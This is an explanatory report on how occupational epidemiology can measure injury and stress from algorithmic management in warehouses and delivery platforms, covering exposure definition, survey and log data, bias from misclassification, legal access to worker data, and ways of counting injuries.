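# Using occupational epidemiology to detect harm from algorithmic management and workplace AI

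## What algorithmic management is and why it might harm workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job: assigning tasks or shifts, setting the pace of work, or monitoring, rating or disciplining workers. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, trace the term to Lee and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015 to explain how ride-hailing companies oversee drivers they do not formally employ. The practice has since spread to warehouses, factories, hospitals, banks and call centres.

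Occupational epidemiology studies whether working conditions cause injury or illness. Its classic subjects are dust, solvents, noise and heavy lifting. A speed target set by a computer is also a working condition, so researchers can treat it as an exposure, meaning a condition whose possible effect on health they are studying, and compare workers who are more exposed to it with workers who are less exposed. Speed targets are harder to study than dust because researchers cannot collect them on a filter and weigh them, and because an employer can change them overnight.

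### The functions in two shifts

Scholars have no agreed list of what the software does, but most lists resemble the three functions that *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) took from older research on how employers control labour. Direction means specifying what a worker must do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work, correcting mistakes and identifying people who fall short. Discipline means punishing and rewarding workers so that they comply. Kellogg and colleagues count recording behaviour as part of evaluation. For health research it makes more sense as a fourth function, monitoring, because an employer can record what people do without rating anyone or acting on the record. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025),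 a study for the European Commission's research centre, goes further and excludes monitoring from algorithmic management.

A shift in one of Amazon's French warehouses involves direction, monitoring, evaluation and discipline. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), a notice from France's data protection authority, describes how workers there carry a scanner and are directed in real time to shelve items, retrieve them or pack parcels. Supervisors may also move workers to another task when orders peak. The scanner is used for monitoring too, since every scan is recorded. One indicator marks any gap of one to ten minutes between scans, and another marks gaps of ten minutes or more as idle time. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, supervisors can see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items in the past hour. For evaluation,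 the system counts an error when someone stows an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the accumulated statistics feed a weekly appraisal. Workers may also have to justify a pause, which is where discipline begins.

The CNIL fined the company €32 million over this system and its video surveillance. In December 2025, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and held that some of the real-time tracking was lawful, as PPC Land reported. The dispute was about privacy law and did not determine whether the scanners harmed anyone.

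For couriers who deliver meals, a phone replaces the scanner and often the supervisor. An app offers an order with a price and a route (direction), then tracks the phone's location to the restaurant and on to the customer (monitoring). The customer gives a star rating, and the app logs a late arrival (evaluation). A courier whose score drops may get fewer offers or lose the account (discipline). The details differ between companies, but the European Union's 2024 directive on platform work covers systems that affect access to assignments, the price of each one, and the suspension of accounts. Riso and colleagues mention workers who resist by faking their GPS position or strategically turning down orders, which matters to researchers who plan to use the app's data as a record of what people did.

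Much of this software is not AI. The 1.25-second rule, for example, is a fixed threshold. The definition in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* covers software "which may include artificial intelligence". Howard (2022) explains in *Algorithms and the future of work* that a rule-based system derives answers from rules and data, while machine learning derives rules from data and answers. The same work pace strains a worker's tendons equally whichever kind of software sets it, but the difference matters for study design, because a fixed rule gives the same exposure in March as in October, whereas a system that keeps learning may change the exposure without anyone announcing it.

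### How many workplaces use it

The most quoted figures come from a survey of employers by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* puts the share of firms with at least one algorithmic management tool at 90% in the United States, 79% on average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The respondents were 6,047 mid-level managers. The polling company Ipsos interviewed them between June and August 2024, and each answered for a workplace of 20 or more people (Stan 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*). The figures are therefore more than two years old, and they depend on what managers knew and were willing to admit.

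The adoption rates also rest on a broad definition. Managers were asked about 15 uses, from allocating shifts to watching for fatigue, and a firm counted as an adopter if it had any one of them. The OECD attributes the high rates to this breadth. Differences between countries are much larger for the harsher tools. Stan reports that software helps to punish poor performance in 67% of US firms but only 4% of French, German, Italian and Spanish ones. It tracks how fast people work in 72% of US firms and 15% of European ones. More than three quarters of US firms use ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms typically use three to five. These figures are more useful for studying injuries than the 90% and 79% adoption rates, because a rota program and an automated speed check with penalties attached are different exposures.

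The share of firms using these systems also doesn't show how many workers are affected. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues draw on interviews with 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025, in which workers reported what automatic systems did to them with little or no human input. Some 24% had their shifts allocated that way and 21% their tasks. Only 7% could lose shifts automatically over a poor rating, and only 5% had a device setting their work speed. Employer surveys can also produce low figures. Riso and colleagues cite one, with narrower questions and a broader sample of workplaces, in which 9% of European establishments allocated work automatically and 7% monitored performance. If 5% of workers have their speed set by a device, a general survey of 1,000 workers would include about 50 of them, too few to say much about an uncommon injury.

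### Three suspected routes to harm

In a warehouse, the first suspected cause of harm is repetition. Each reach, grip and lift loads muscles, tendons and joints, which recover between movements. Raising the rate from 300 items an hour to 400 cuts the time for each item from 12 seconds to 9, and increases the number handled in an eight-hour shift from 2,400 to 3,200. Faster movements also need more force to start and stop, and workers in a hurry have less time to fetch a step or ask for help with a heavy box. The likely result is a musculoskeletal disorder (MSD), an injury or pain in muscles, tendons, joints or nerves.

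Software can add to physical strain in two ways. It can raise the target rate, which is the speed an employer tells a worker to reach, and by logging short pauses it can discourage the small rests that people used to take without asking. Only the achieved rate, the speed the worker actually reaches, can strain a shoulder, so a target that everyone ignores or already beats should do no damage this way. Assembly lines set the pace of work long before anyone carried a scanner, and Howard's phrase for the new version, "digital Taylorism", refers to Frederick Taylor's scientific management. Software may extend this control because it can time every worker, on every item, all day.

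The second route is psychological and draws on two models of job stress. Robert Karasek's demand-control model, from 1979, describes jobs by their demands (how much work, how fast) and by the worker's control (a say in how and when to do it, and a chance to use skill). Strain should be worst where demands are high and control is low. A surgeon and a packer may both work at full speed, but the surgeon decides the next step. Later versions add support from colleagues and supervisors as a third element. Algorithmic management could affect all three at once, because the target raises demands, the prescribed sequence removes choice, and a worker with nine seconds per item has little time to talk to colleagues. An unexplained score adds to the strain because the worker cannot tell what would improve it.

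The job demands-resources model, a broader scheme from 2001, defines a demand as anything that requires sustained effort, and a resource as anything that helps a person meet demands or grow in the job, such as useful feedback, predictable hours or a helpful boss. When demands exceed resources, workers move towards exhaustion and burnout. Good resources motivate workers and reduce the effect of the demands. Software can be either a demand or a resource. For example, a screen that shows a nurse which patient needs help next might be a resource, but adding a countdown might make it a demand.

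Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, drew mainly on this second model to review 39 papers and reports from 2022 to 2024. They conclude that the software tends to raise workload and time pressure while reducing control and social contact, and they link this imbalance to stress, burnout, anxiety, fatigue and accidents. These findings fit the theory well, but perhaps partly because the reviewers chose studies for their bearing on psychosocial consequences. For the same reason, the review cannot show how often such software does no harm. Across the whole EU workforce, the loss of control looks slight. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.04 between automated direction and workers' autonomy, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. That correlation is unadjusted and pools occupations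 as different as lorry driver and bank clerk, and they present it as a first exploration.

On the road, the worry is that incentives encourage workers to take risks. Suppose an app pays a courier €4 a delivery. Making four deliveries in an hour instead of three raises earnings from €12 to €16, and the quickest way to fit in the fourth is to ride faster, jump a light or read the next address while moving. The courier earns the extra €4 every time and almost never crashes. Ratings can add to the pressure if customers mark couriers down for lateness, and a bonus for a long streak of orders rewards riding on when tired or in the rain. Piece rates are old, and lorry drivers paid by the trip have long had a similar incentive. Here too the software can reduce harm as well as cause it, since an employer that tracks a van can use the data to stop speeding or enforce rest breaks. Riso and colleagues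 suggest that legal compliance and safety may explain part of the heavy monitoring in transport.

The possible benefits go beyond safer driving. Software that plans shorter routes through a warehouse reduces walking, and machines it directs can do some of the lifting. A program with data on which tasks strain the back and which strain the wrists could rotate workers between them before they get hurt. Howard expects sensors to warn workers of hazardous substances or nearby dangers. Couriers who choose when to log in can fit work around children or a bad knee, if they can afford to miss the busy hours. Most of these benefits have yet to be realized, and an employer can use the time saved on walking for rest or for picking more items. The same system might then reduce sprained ankles but increase sore shoulders, so it makes sense to count different injuries separately.

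### The epidemiology the rest depends on

Researchers have to compare workers to get evidence that a plausible route to harm has actually harmed anyone. The table below shows one year of data for two groups in an imaginary warehouse company, one that works to an automated speed target and one that does not.

| Goods handled | Speed target | Years worked | Injuries | Injuries per 100 years worked |
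|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 300 | 36 | 12.0 |
| Heavy | No | 100 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Light | Yes | 100 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Light | No | 300 | 12 | 4.0 |
| All | Yes | 400 | 42 | 10.5 |
| All | No | 400 | 20 | 5.0 |

The last column is the incidence rate, which is the number of new cases divided by the time worked by the people who could have become cases. Two people who each work half the year count as one year of work, which matters in a trade where many stay only a few months. The rate ratio is one rate divided by the other, here 10.5 / 5.0 = 2.1, so injuries happen about twice as often under the target.

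Chance alone could produce some of that gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For a rate ratio, the usual method takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/42 + 1/20), where 42 and 20 are the injury counts, and converts the results back. This gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.6. If researchers could repeat the study many times and chance were the only source of error, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true ratio. The width depends mostly on the number of injuries, not the number of workers, so a study of thousands of workers can still give an imprecise estimate for a rare outcome.

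The comparison is unfair in a way the interval does not account for. Workers with the target spent three quarters of their time on heavy goods, while the others spent only a quarter, and handling heavy goods causes injuries with or without a target. Weight is a confounder here, a cause of the outcome that is also linked to the exposure and so distorts the comparison. The rate ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5 among workers on heavy goods and 6 / 4 = 1.5 among those on light goods. Pooling the two comparisons with a standard method called Mantel–Haenszel gives 1.5, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.8. The apparent doubling is now a 50% increase, and the data are compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a near-tripling of injuries, so they do not show that the target is safe.

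A mediator is a step on the path from exposure to outcome. It looks similar to a confounder in a spreadsheet, but researchers measuring the target's full effect should not adjust for it. If the target makes people work faster and the speed injures them, achieved rate is a mediator. A researcher who compared only workers moving at the same speed might find a ratio of 1.0 and wrongly conclude that the target was harmless, because the comparison removed the effect of speed. Statistical tests can't establish whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. If managers had assigned the heavy goods before the target existed, weight is a confounder and 1.5 is the fairer figure. If the software steered heavier boxes to the people with targets, weight is part of how the software harmed them, and 2.1 is nearer the truth.

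The table describes a cohort study, which follows a defined group over time and records who gets hurt. A cross-sectional study is cheaper. It collects data on each person's work and health at the same time, and only once, so it counts existing cases (prevalence) rather than new ones. Suppose that each injury in the table struck a different person and left lasting pain. Suppose also that 30 of the 42 people injured under the target then quit, along with five of the 20 injured without one, and that healthy newcomers replaced them. A survey on the last day of the year would find 12 people in pain among 400 with the target and 15 among 400 without. The prevalence ratio would be 0.8, so the target would look mildly protective. The survey also could not establish the order of events, because someone with a bad back may have moved to a job without a target after the injury. The large European surveys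 of algorithmic management are cross-sectional.

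## Measuring a worker's exposure to algorithmic management

In the imaginary warehouse company, each worker either had a speed target or did not. A real employer may introduce scanners, targets, automated warnings and robots in the same building within a few months. A researcher who then classifies workers only by whether they have "an algorithm" cannot tell which of these changes harmed anyone.

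### Choosing the comparison

A usable definition of exposure specifies one component of the system, its intensity, its duration and the alternative it is compared with. The phrase "exposed to algorithmic management" specifies none of these. A better definition would be "had an automated target of 400 items an hour for at least 12 weeks, rather than an automated target of 300 in the same job, with the same scanners and the same penalties". If injuries differ between those two groups, the higher target is a plausible reason, because little else differs.

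The alternative is the easiest part to forget, and changing it changes the question.

| Question | Exposed workers | Comparison workers | Same in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a faster target injure people? | Automated target of 400 an hour | Automated target of 300 an hour | Goods, tools, penalties |
| Does it matter that software sets the target? | Automated target of 400 | Supervisor's target of 400 | Goods, tools, penalties |
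| Do automatic warnings matter? | Target of 400, software issues warnings | Target of 400, a supervisor decides whether to warn | Goods, tools, monitoring |
| Does monitoring of pauses matter? | Scanner records each worker's pauses | Scanner records stock only | Goods, target |

A study that compared an automated target of 400 with a supervisor's target of 300 couldn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the software. Separating them matters because a regulator who wants to cap speeds needs evidence on the first, and an employer deciding whether to replace the software needs evidence on the second. Some comparisons are impossible because a system can't automatically punish people for pauses it hasn't recorded. An employer can monitor pauses without punishing anyone, so researchers can isolate the effect of monitoring more easily than that of automatic discipline.

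The period over which to measure exposure depends on the injury. A fall while hurrying has to do with the minutes before it, whereas tendon pain may build up over weeks or months. An average over a long period can hide spells of heavy work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on a two-year study of Amazon's American warehouse workers, using online forums and 16 interviews. Workers in the forums put the standard rate for new pickers, who fetch items from shelves, at just over 200 items an hour, and the rate in peak season at 420. Someone who worked six weeks at 200 and six at 420 would average 310, the same as someone who worked at 310 throughout. If tendons recover from moderate loads but not from heavy ones, the two workers have very different risks. It is safer to record the rate for each shift and decide afterwards how to summarise it.

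### Asking workers

Asking workers is the simplest way to find out what software does to them. Researchers can reach people in thousands of workplaces without any employer's permission, and can learn what workers believe, which logs don't record. If the harm comes through stress, a worker's belief that someone is timing every pause may matter more than whether the belief is true.

The shortest questionnaires record only whether a function is present. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) uses a telephone survey of 27,242 European workers conducted in spring 2022. Interviewers asked in three separate questions whether, to the worker's knowledge, the organisation used digital devices to "supervise or monitor your work and behavior personally", to "automatically allocate tasks, working time,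 or shifts to you", and to "have your performance rated by third parties". Between 28% and 31% of workers said yes to each.

These questions are quick to answer but imprecise. The monitoring question does not mention automation, so a supervisor watching a camera feed would count. A courier whose app records every metre of the journey and a clerk whose manager checks log-in times once a month could also both truthfully answer yes to it. The ratings question covers customer star ratings but could miss a score calculated by the employer's own software. None of the three questions covers speed targets, the component of algorithmic management most likely to cause shoulder strain.

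Müller and colleagues added the answers to make a score from 0 to 3. This is convenient, but it gives a rota program the same weight as constant surveillance. When they entered the three functions separately in the analysis, only monitoring was associated with all five health complaints they examined, which the total score does not show. The 5.8% of the sample who did not know the answer had no score. The researchers treated these replies as missing and estimated them statistically from the rest of the data. This is a standard way to handle skipped questions, but not knowing whether software monitors you may be part of your working conditions, since employers differ in how much they explain.

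Longer questionnaires measure how much algorithmic management a worker is exposed to. The best known is the Algorithmic Management Questionnaire (AMQ), which Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues developed with 1,332 gig workers. Its 20 items cover monitoring, goal setting, scheduling, performance rating and pay, and workers rate how much automated systems do each of these. In its developers' tests, the items fell into those five groups, people with higher scores had less autonomy, and the scores reflected real differences between systems as well as between individuals. These tests used only gig workers, and a nurse or a packer might understand the questions differently. The Algorithmic Management and Platform Work survey (AMPWork), run by the European Commission's research centre, has items on particular practices, such as the automatic allocation of shifts, and includes ordinary employees.

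Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, drew on both for an 11-item Swedish scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81. Alpha usually runs from 0 to 1 and rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. A value of 0.81 is good, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. The Swedish items also formed a single factor, meaning one underlying dimension accounted for most of what they had in common. This justifies a total score, but it also suggests that the functions tend to occur together in Swedish logistics. If so, the scale cannot separate the effect of a target from that of surveillance.

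Workers can underestimate or overestimate how much of their monitoring is automated. Some of the Amazon workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed did not learn in their first days how the company measured them, and found out by accident or from a colleague. One wondered how a manager could know how many packages he had handled. Another assumed that the computer tracked all her work, then discovered that managers entered some of it by hand. In a survey, the first might have underreported automated monitoring and the second might have overreported it.

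Asking workers about specific events should reduce such errors. A packer may not know what software the company runs, but can probably say whether a screen showed an hourly target during the last shift, what the target was, and what happened the last time they fell below it. Asking when the target last changed would show how long the current one has applied. Four questions like these would define an exposure better than a general question about algorithms.

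### Reading the logs

Many employers already hold much more detailed records. Amazon's tracking system, as Cheon and Erickson describe it, combines scanners, badges, workstation computers, cameras and a phone app. A researcher can use the scan times alone to calculate how many items a worker handled each hour and how long each gap between scans lasted. If the employer also keeps targets and warnings, the researcher can see who missed a target and whether they were warned. These records don't depend on workers' memories, and a worker's later depression can't alter them.

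However, companies built these systems to manage stock and staff, and they don't record some work. Amazon workers distinguish "direct" jobs, such as stowing, picking and packing, from "indirect" ones, such as restocking stations or clearing empty containers. Indirect jobs often involve no scans. One worker who trained colleagues had to type in a code to explain her time, because otherwise she would have appeared idle.

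This can distort even a simple rate. Suppose a picker handles 2,400 items in an eight-hour shift but spends two of those hours clearing containers. Dividing by eight gives 300 items an hour, although the picker's shoulder was exposed to 400 an hour for six hours. If nobody entered the code, the other two hours look like idleness. The error is worse if managers move people with sore backs to indirect work. Their recorded rate then falls and their recorded idle time rises just after they get hurt, and a careless analyst could conclude that idle workers are prone to back pain.

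Scans are also a poor measure of weight. A hundred bottles of nail varnish and a hundred bags of dog food both produce a hundred scans, so researchers need the product data too. A high scan rate may not always mean the same number of lifts, either. Cheon and Erickson collected the "tricks" workers use to cope with the metrics, and most of them serve to keep the rate high. When a courier switches between two delivery apps during a shift, each company records only part of the work, so either log alone would understate the courier's hours and workload.

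#### Target rate and achieved rate

An exposure dataset needs separate columns for the target rate and the achieved rate. Suppose a packer named Ana has a target of 400 items an hour and packs 400. Ben has the same target but packs 320. Chloe has a target of 300 but packs 400 because she likes to finish early. Ana and Chloe put the same load on their shoulders, but only Ana risks a warning if she slows down. Ben works more slowly but may be the most anxious, because he falls 80 items short every hour. A researcher with only the achieved rates would treat Ana and Chloe as identical and Ben as the least exposed.

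Comparing achieved rates can also confuse cause and effect, because pain slows people down. If workers like Ben slowed down because their wrists already hurt, the comparison might show the most wrist pain among slow workers and make speed look protective. A target that applies to everyone in a job avoids this problem because it does not fall when one person gets hurt. An employer or a regulator can also change the target directly. Researchers who have only achieved rates can study whether fast work causes injuries, but not whether the software made people work fast. This limitation is common. The public injury data for Amazon, for example, contain no target rates.

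Researchers who collect data on both targets and actual working speed can test the suspected route to harm in two steps. They can check whether workers speed up when the target rises, and then whether injuries rise when workers speed up. If tendon injuries rise after a target increase but nobody's speed changed, researchers should look for something else that changed at the same time.

#### Dating the software

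Every record also needs to include the version of the software that was running. Amazon's French system counted a gap of more than ten minutes between scans as idle time. If an update cut that threshold to five minutes, a worker with ten seven-minute gaps a week would go from no recorded idle time to 70 minutes without working any differently. An analyst who didn't know about the update could mistake the increase for a change in the worker's behavior.

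The same update also changes workers' actual exposure, because those 70 minutes may now lead to questions from a supervisor. The researcher therefore needs the raw scan times, to calculate idle time by one rule throughout, and the date of the change, to compare workers before and after it. Recording the whole year as "uses system X" would average the two periods together. The vendor's release date is not enough, because sites may install the update weeks apart or switch some features off. If the system learns from data, its targets may change while the version number stays the same, so the only reliable record is the target each worker received on each shift.

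### Buildings, job titles and direct observation

When researchers have no access to workers or logs, they sometimes classify whole buildings, for example by whether a warehouse has robots, which outsiders can often find out. In a typical robotic warehouse, machines bring shelves to a worker who stands at a station. This reduces walking, but it may increase reaching and twisting and allow the employer to set a higher target. The building may also be newer and larger and handle smaller goods. A warehouse without robots can use the same scanners, warnings and idle-time rules. Comparing the two types of building may therefore be a fair test of a package of changes, but it does not compare workers with and without algorithmic management. Classifying whole buildings also assigns the same exposure to everyone on the site, including electricians and canteen staff.

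A job-exposure matrix is a table that gives each occupation an estimated exposure. Occupational epidemiologists have long used such tables for dust and chemicals when they know only a person's job title from a medical or census record. For algorithmic management, the table might list the share of order pickers who have an automated speed target. Suppose 40% of pickers and no shop assistants have a target, and a target raises the yearly risk of shoulder injury from 5% to 10%. The risk among all pickers is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%, compared with 5% among shop assistants. The risk ratio is only 1.4, but dividing the difference of two percentage points by 0.4 gives the five points that a target adds.

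The recovery works only if nothing else about the two jobs affects shoulders, and pickers lift more than shop assistants do. The chief weakness of a matrix here is that management software and heavy work often occur in the same occupations. A matrix also gives the same score to a picker with a scanner in a large warehouse and a picker with a paper list in a family firm. One based on a 2024 survey may be out of date by 2027. The data are also thin, because dividing the survey's 70,316 workers among 27 EU countries and 100 occupations leaves about 26 people for each entry. A major advantage of a matrix is that a worker's mood cannot affect the score.

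The most direct way to measure physical strain is to have a trained observer count lifts and note awkward postures, or to record movement through a whole shift with sensors on the wrist, arm and back. Neither method reveals the worker's target, or whether a person or a program set it, so researchers have to combine them with logs or interviews. The cost usually limits these methods to a few dozen workers for a few shifts, and people may move differently when they know someone is measuring them. Sensors can also alarm workers who already feel watched, particularly if the employer could obtain the data. Observation and sensors are most useful for checking cheaper methods. If 50 workers wear sensors for a week, researchers can find out whether 400 scans an hour means twice as many reaches as 200, or whether the extra scans are mostly small items from the same box.

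### How errors shrink or inflate a result

Misclassification, or placing people in the wrong exposure group, can have large effects. Suppose 5,000 workers have a speed target and 10% of them are injured in a year, while 5,000 have no target and 5% are injured. The groups have 500 and 250 injuries, so the true risk ratio is 2.0. Now suppose researchers measure exposure with a questionnaire that correctly classifies 70% of exposed workers (its sensitivity) and 80% of unexposed workers (its specificity).

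| Questionnaire result | Truly exposed | Truly unexposed | All workers | Injuries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 3,500 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 350 + 50 = 400 | 8.9% |
| Unexposed | 1,500 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 150 + 200 = 350 | 6.4% |

The observed risk ratio is 8.9 / 6.4, or about 1.4, so a true doubling of risk appears as a 40% increase even though the questionnaire classifies three in four people correctly. Each group contains many people who belong in the other, which brings the groups' observed risks closer together. Recruiting more workers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this bias.

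Researchers who know the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity can correct the counts. If the questionnaire classifies X people out of N as exposed, the true number is (X − (1 − specificity) × N) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For all workers this gives (4,500 − 2,000) / 0.5 = 5,000, and for the injured (400 − 150) / 0.5 = 500, which restores the ratio of 2.0. But a small error in the sensitivity can change the result considerably. If the researchers used 60% instead of the true 70%, the formula would give a ratio of 3.0. They therefore need a validation study, for example of a few hundred workers with both questionnaire answers and logs. Cronbach's alpha cannot replace this study, because it compares workers' answers with one another, not with an outside record.

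The shrinkage also depends on injured and uninjured workers making the same errors. With two exposure groups, such errors pull the ratio towards 1.0 on average, but with three groups, such as low, moderate and high, they can push the middle group's ratio in either direction.

When the errors depend on health, they can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose again that software monitors half of 10,000 workers, and that 10% of each half are distressed, so monitoring makes no difference. Workers who are not distressed report monitoring with the same 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity as before. Distressed workers are more alert to surveillance and quicker to suspect it, so their sensitivity is 85% and their specificity 65%. Of the 1,000 distressed workers, 600 report monitoring (425 correctly and 175 wrongly). Of the 9,000 others, 4,050 do. Distress therefore affects 600 of the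 4,650 workers who report monitoring (12.9%) and 400 of the 5,350 who do not (7.5%). This gives a ratio of 1.7, although the true ratio is 1.0.

This is a serious problem for surveys that ask the same people about their software and their mood in the same interview. A ratio of 1.4 from such a survey could be a true doubling that measurement error has diluted, or it could be an artefact. The ratio would be inflated even if distressed workers reported accurately, because they may notice monitoring that their contented colleagues overlook. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring exposure months before they measure health, by asking about events rather than impressions, or by giving each worker the average answer of colleagues in the same team. Logs, if researchers can get them, remove this bias from the exposure measure altogether.

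### Legal routes to the data

Researchers have no general right to an employer's logs. They can negotiate for access, but Cheon and Erickson argue that a partnership with Amazon would have constrained the conclusions they could draw. The alternative is to ask workers to use their own legal rights to obtain their data and share it with researchers.

In the United States, the most useful laws concern warehouse quotas. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota, meaning a speed or output standard that workers can be penalized for missing. Workers who believe a quota has made them miss a break or violate a safety law can also request the latest 90 days of their own work-speed data, which the employer must provide within 21 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws, and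 New York's also lets workers request aggregated speed data for similar employees at the same site.

Researchers need both the target rate in the quota description and the achieved rate in the speed data. But 90 days of data is a short window for an injury that took a year to develop. California's condition for requesting data also favours workers who already think the quota is harming them, so a study built on these requests could overrepresent both the stressed and the injured. Employers may also dispute that they have quotas. In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide written quotas at two warehouses. Amazon contested the fine, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged individuals against the performance of the rest of the site. If so, each worker's target depends on colleagues' speed, and a researcher would need everybody's data to calculate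 it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. That can include scans, ratings and warnings. It does not include colleagues' data, so researchers need many volunteers to build a comparison group. The GDPR also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, which protects workers but may destroy the exposure history before anyone develops an injury. Researchers would therefore do better to have volunteers request their records every few months from the start of a study than to wait until injuries appear.

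People who work through apps should soon have stronger rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, platforms must disclose what they monitor, the main parameters of their automated decisions and the weight given to each. They must do so before introducing any change that affects working conditions, so a file of these notices would help researchers work out when the software changed. Workers can also have their data, including ratings, sent directly to a third party free of charge, and that provision does not exclude universities.

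The directive also requires platforms to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them and, on request, the average weekly hours of those who do so regularly. Researchers need figures like these for the denominator of an injury rate, although an average doesn't show who worked 60 hours. Platforms must also evaluate the risk of accidents and of psychosocial and ergonomic harm from their systems, but only for workers with an employment relationship, which excludes self-employed couriers. Platforms may not collect data about people while they are neither working nor offering to work, so the logs will have a gap and researchers will have to ask couriers about rest, second jobs and hours on other apps.

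All this depends on national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that all but four member states had missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that about half of the countries without a law were debating one and that France was still drafting its own. For now, a study that relies on the new rights would be easier to run in Italy than in France.

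The directive does not cover ordinary employees in warehouses, hospitals or call centres. The European Commission plans to address this with a Quality Jobs Act. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it invited unions and employers to comment by 28 September on five areas, including algorithmic management, and promised a proposal later in the year. Pape (2026) cautioned in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a European Parliament briefing from July, that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five. The act was still only a plan on 30 November, when Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management.

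Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to give workers information about which systems their employer uses and what criteria those systems apply, and to make employers assess health risks before and during use. They point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets, and that the EU's AI Act excludes software that does not meet its definition of AI. That could exclude a fixed rule like Amazon's 1.25-second threshold. Even after the Commission adopts a proposal, the European Parliament and national governments will have to agree on it. For some time, then, a packer in a European warehouse who wants to give a researcher their scan times will still have to request them under the GDPR.

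## Counting injuries, pain and stress

Suppose Ana, the packer who keeps up with a target of 400 items an hour, develops a sore shoulder. It keeps her awake in March. In April she asks the warehouse's first-aid room for ice, in May a doctor prescribes painkillers, and in June her manager moves her to a desk for three weeks. Researchers could count her as a case in any of those months, or never, depending on which outcome they measure.

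### Injuries by severity

American employers classify an injury mainly by what happened after it. The mildest cases need only first aid, such as cold packs, bandages or ordinary doses of over-the-counter painkillers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, does not require employers to log these cases, though many large companies keep their own notes. First-aid visits are often the earliest record of strain in a company's files, and they are common enough to study in a single building. But workers have to feel free to go. If a scanner counts a ten-minute gap as idle time, a packer with a sore wrist has a reason to stay at the bench, so stricter monitoring could reduce visits while pain increases.

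Ana's shoulder becomes a recordable injury in May, when she gets a prescription for it. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by Senator Bernie Sanders's majority staff, sets out the federal rule. An employer must log a work injury or illness that leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. The shoulder may be no worse than it was in April, but a prescription counts as medical treatment and ice does not. If two workers with the same inflamed tendon see different doctors, one injury may be logged and the other not.

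In June she becomes a restricted-duty case. If she had stayed home, the employer would have recorded days away from work, which rank as more serious. OSHA found that 35% of cases in the 2024 records led to days away and 29% to restricted work or a transfer. Among the cases with detailed reports, the median absence was nine days and the median restriction was 16. Counting only these two groups leaves out many minor injuries, but a strained tendon may take months to lead to either outcome. Whether it is recorded as restricted duty or days away also depends partly on whether the employer has a desk job to offer.

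Employers under federal jurisdiction must also report severe injuries directly to OSHA, meaning those that lead to inpatient hospitalization, amputation or the loss of an eye. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) gives 9,034 reports, including 7,327 hospitalizations and 2,426 amputations, with some injuries in both groups. Federal OSHA covers only about half of American workers. Severe injury reports are useful for studying crushing injuries from forklifts and robots, but they will almost never include a shoulder problem like Ana's.

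### Claims, absence and questionnaires

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays medical bills and part of lost wages after a work injury. Claims files include diagnoses and costs, and researchers can often get them from a state agency or an insurer without involving the employer. But a worker must file the claim, and the insurer must accept that work caused the injury, which is easier to show for a fall than for a tendon that wore down over a year. In most US states, workers are paid for lost wages only after several days off. Many states restrict claims for stress without a physical injury, and self-employed couriers usually have no coverage.

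Sickness absence includes conditions that nobody has blamed on work, such as depression, but it also includes flu. Sweden and Denmark keep national registers of longer absences, which researchers can link to people's jobs. Absence depends on sick pay as well as on health, because someone who would lose a day's wages may work despite being in pain. If a company tightened its absence rules in the same month that it introduced speed targets, absence could fall while health got worse.

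Questionnaires can detect harm before anyone seeks treatment. The Nordic Musculoskeletal Questionnaire, a standard survey of aches and pains, covers trouble in nine regions of the body over the past 12 months and the past seven days, so Ana would have counted as a case in March.

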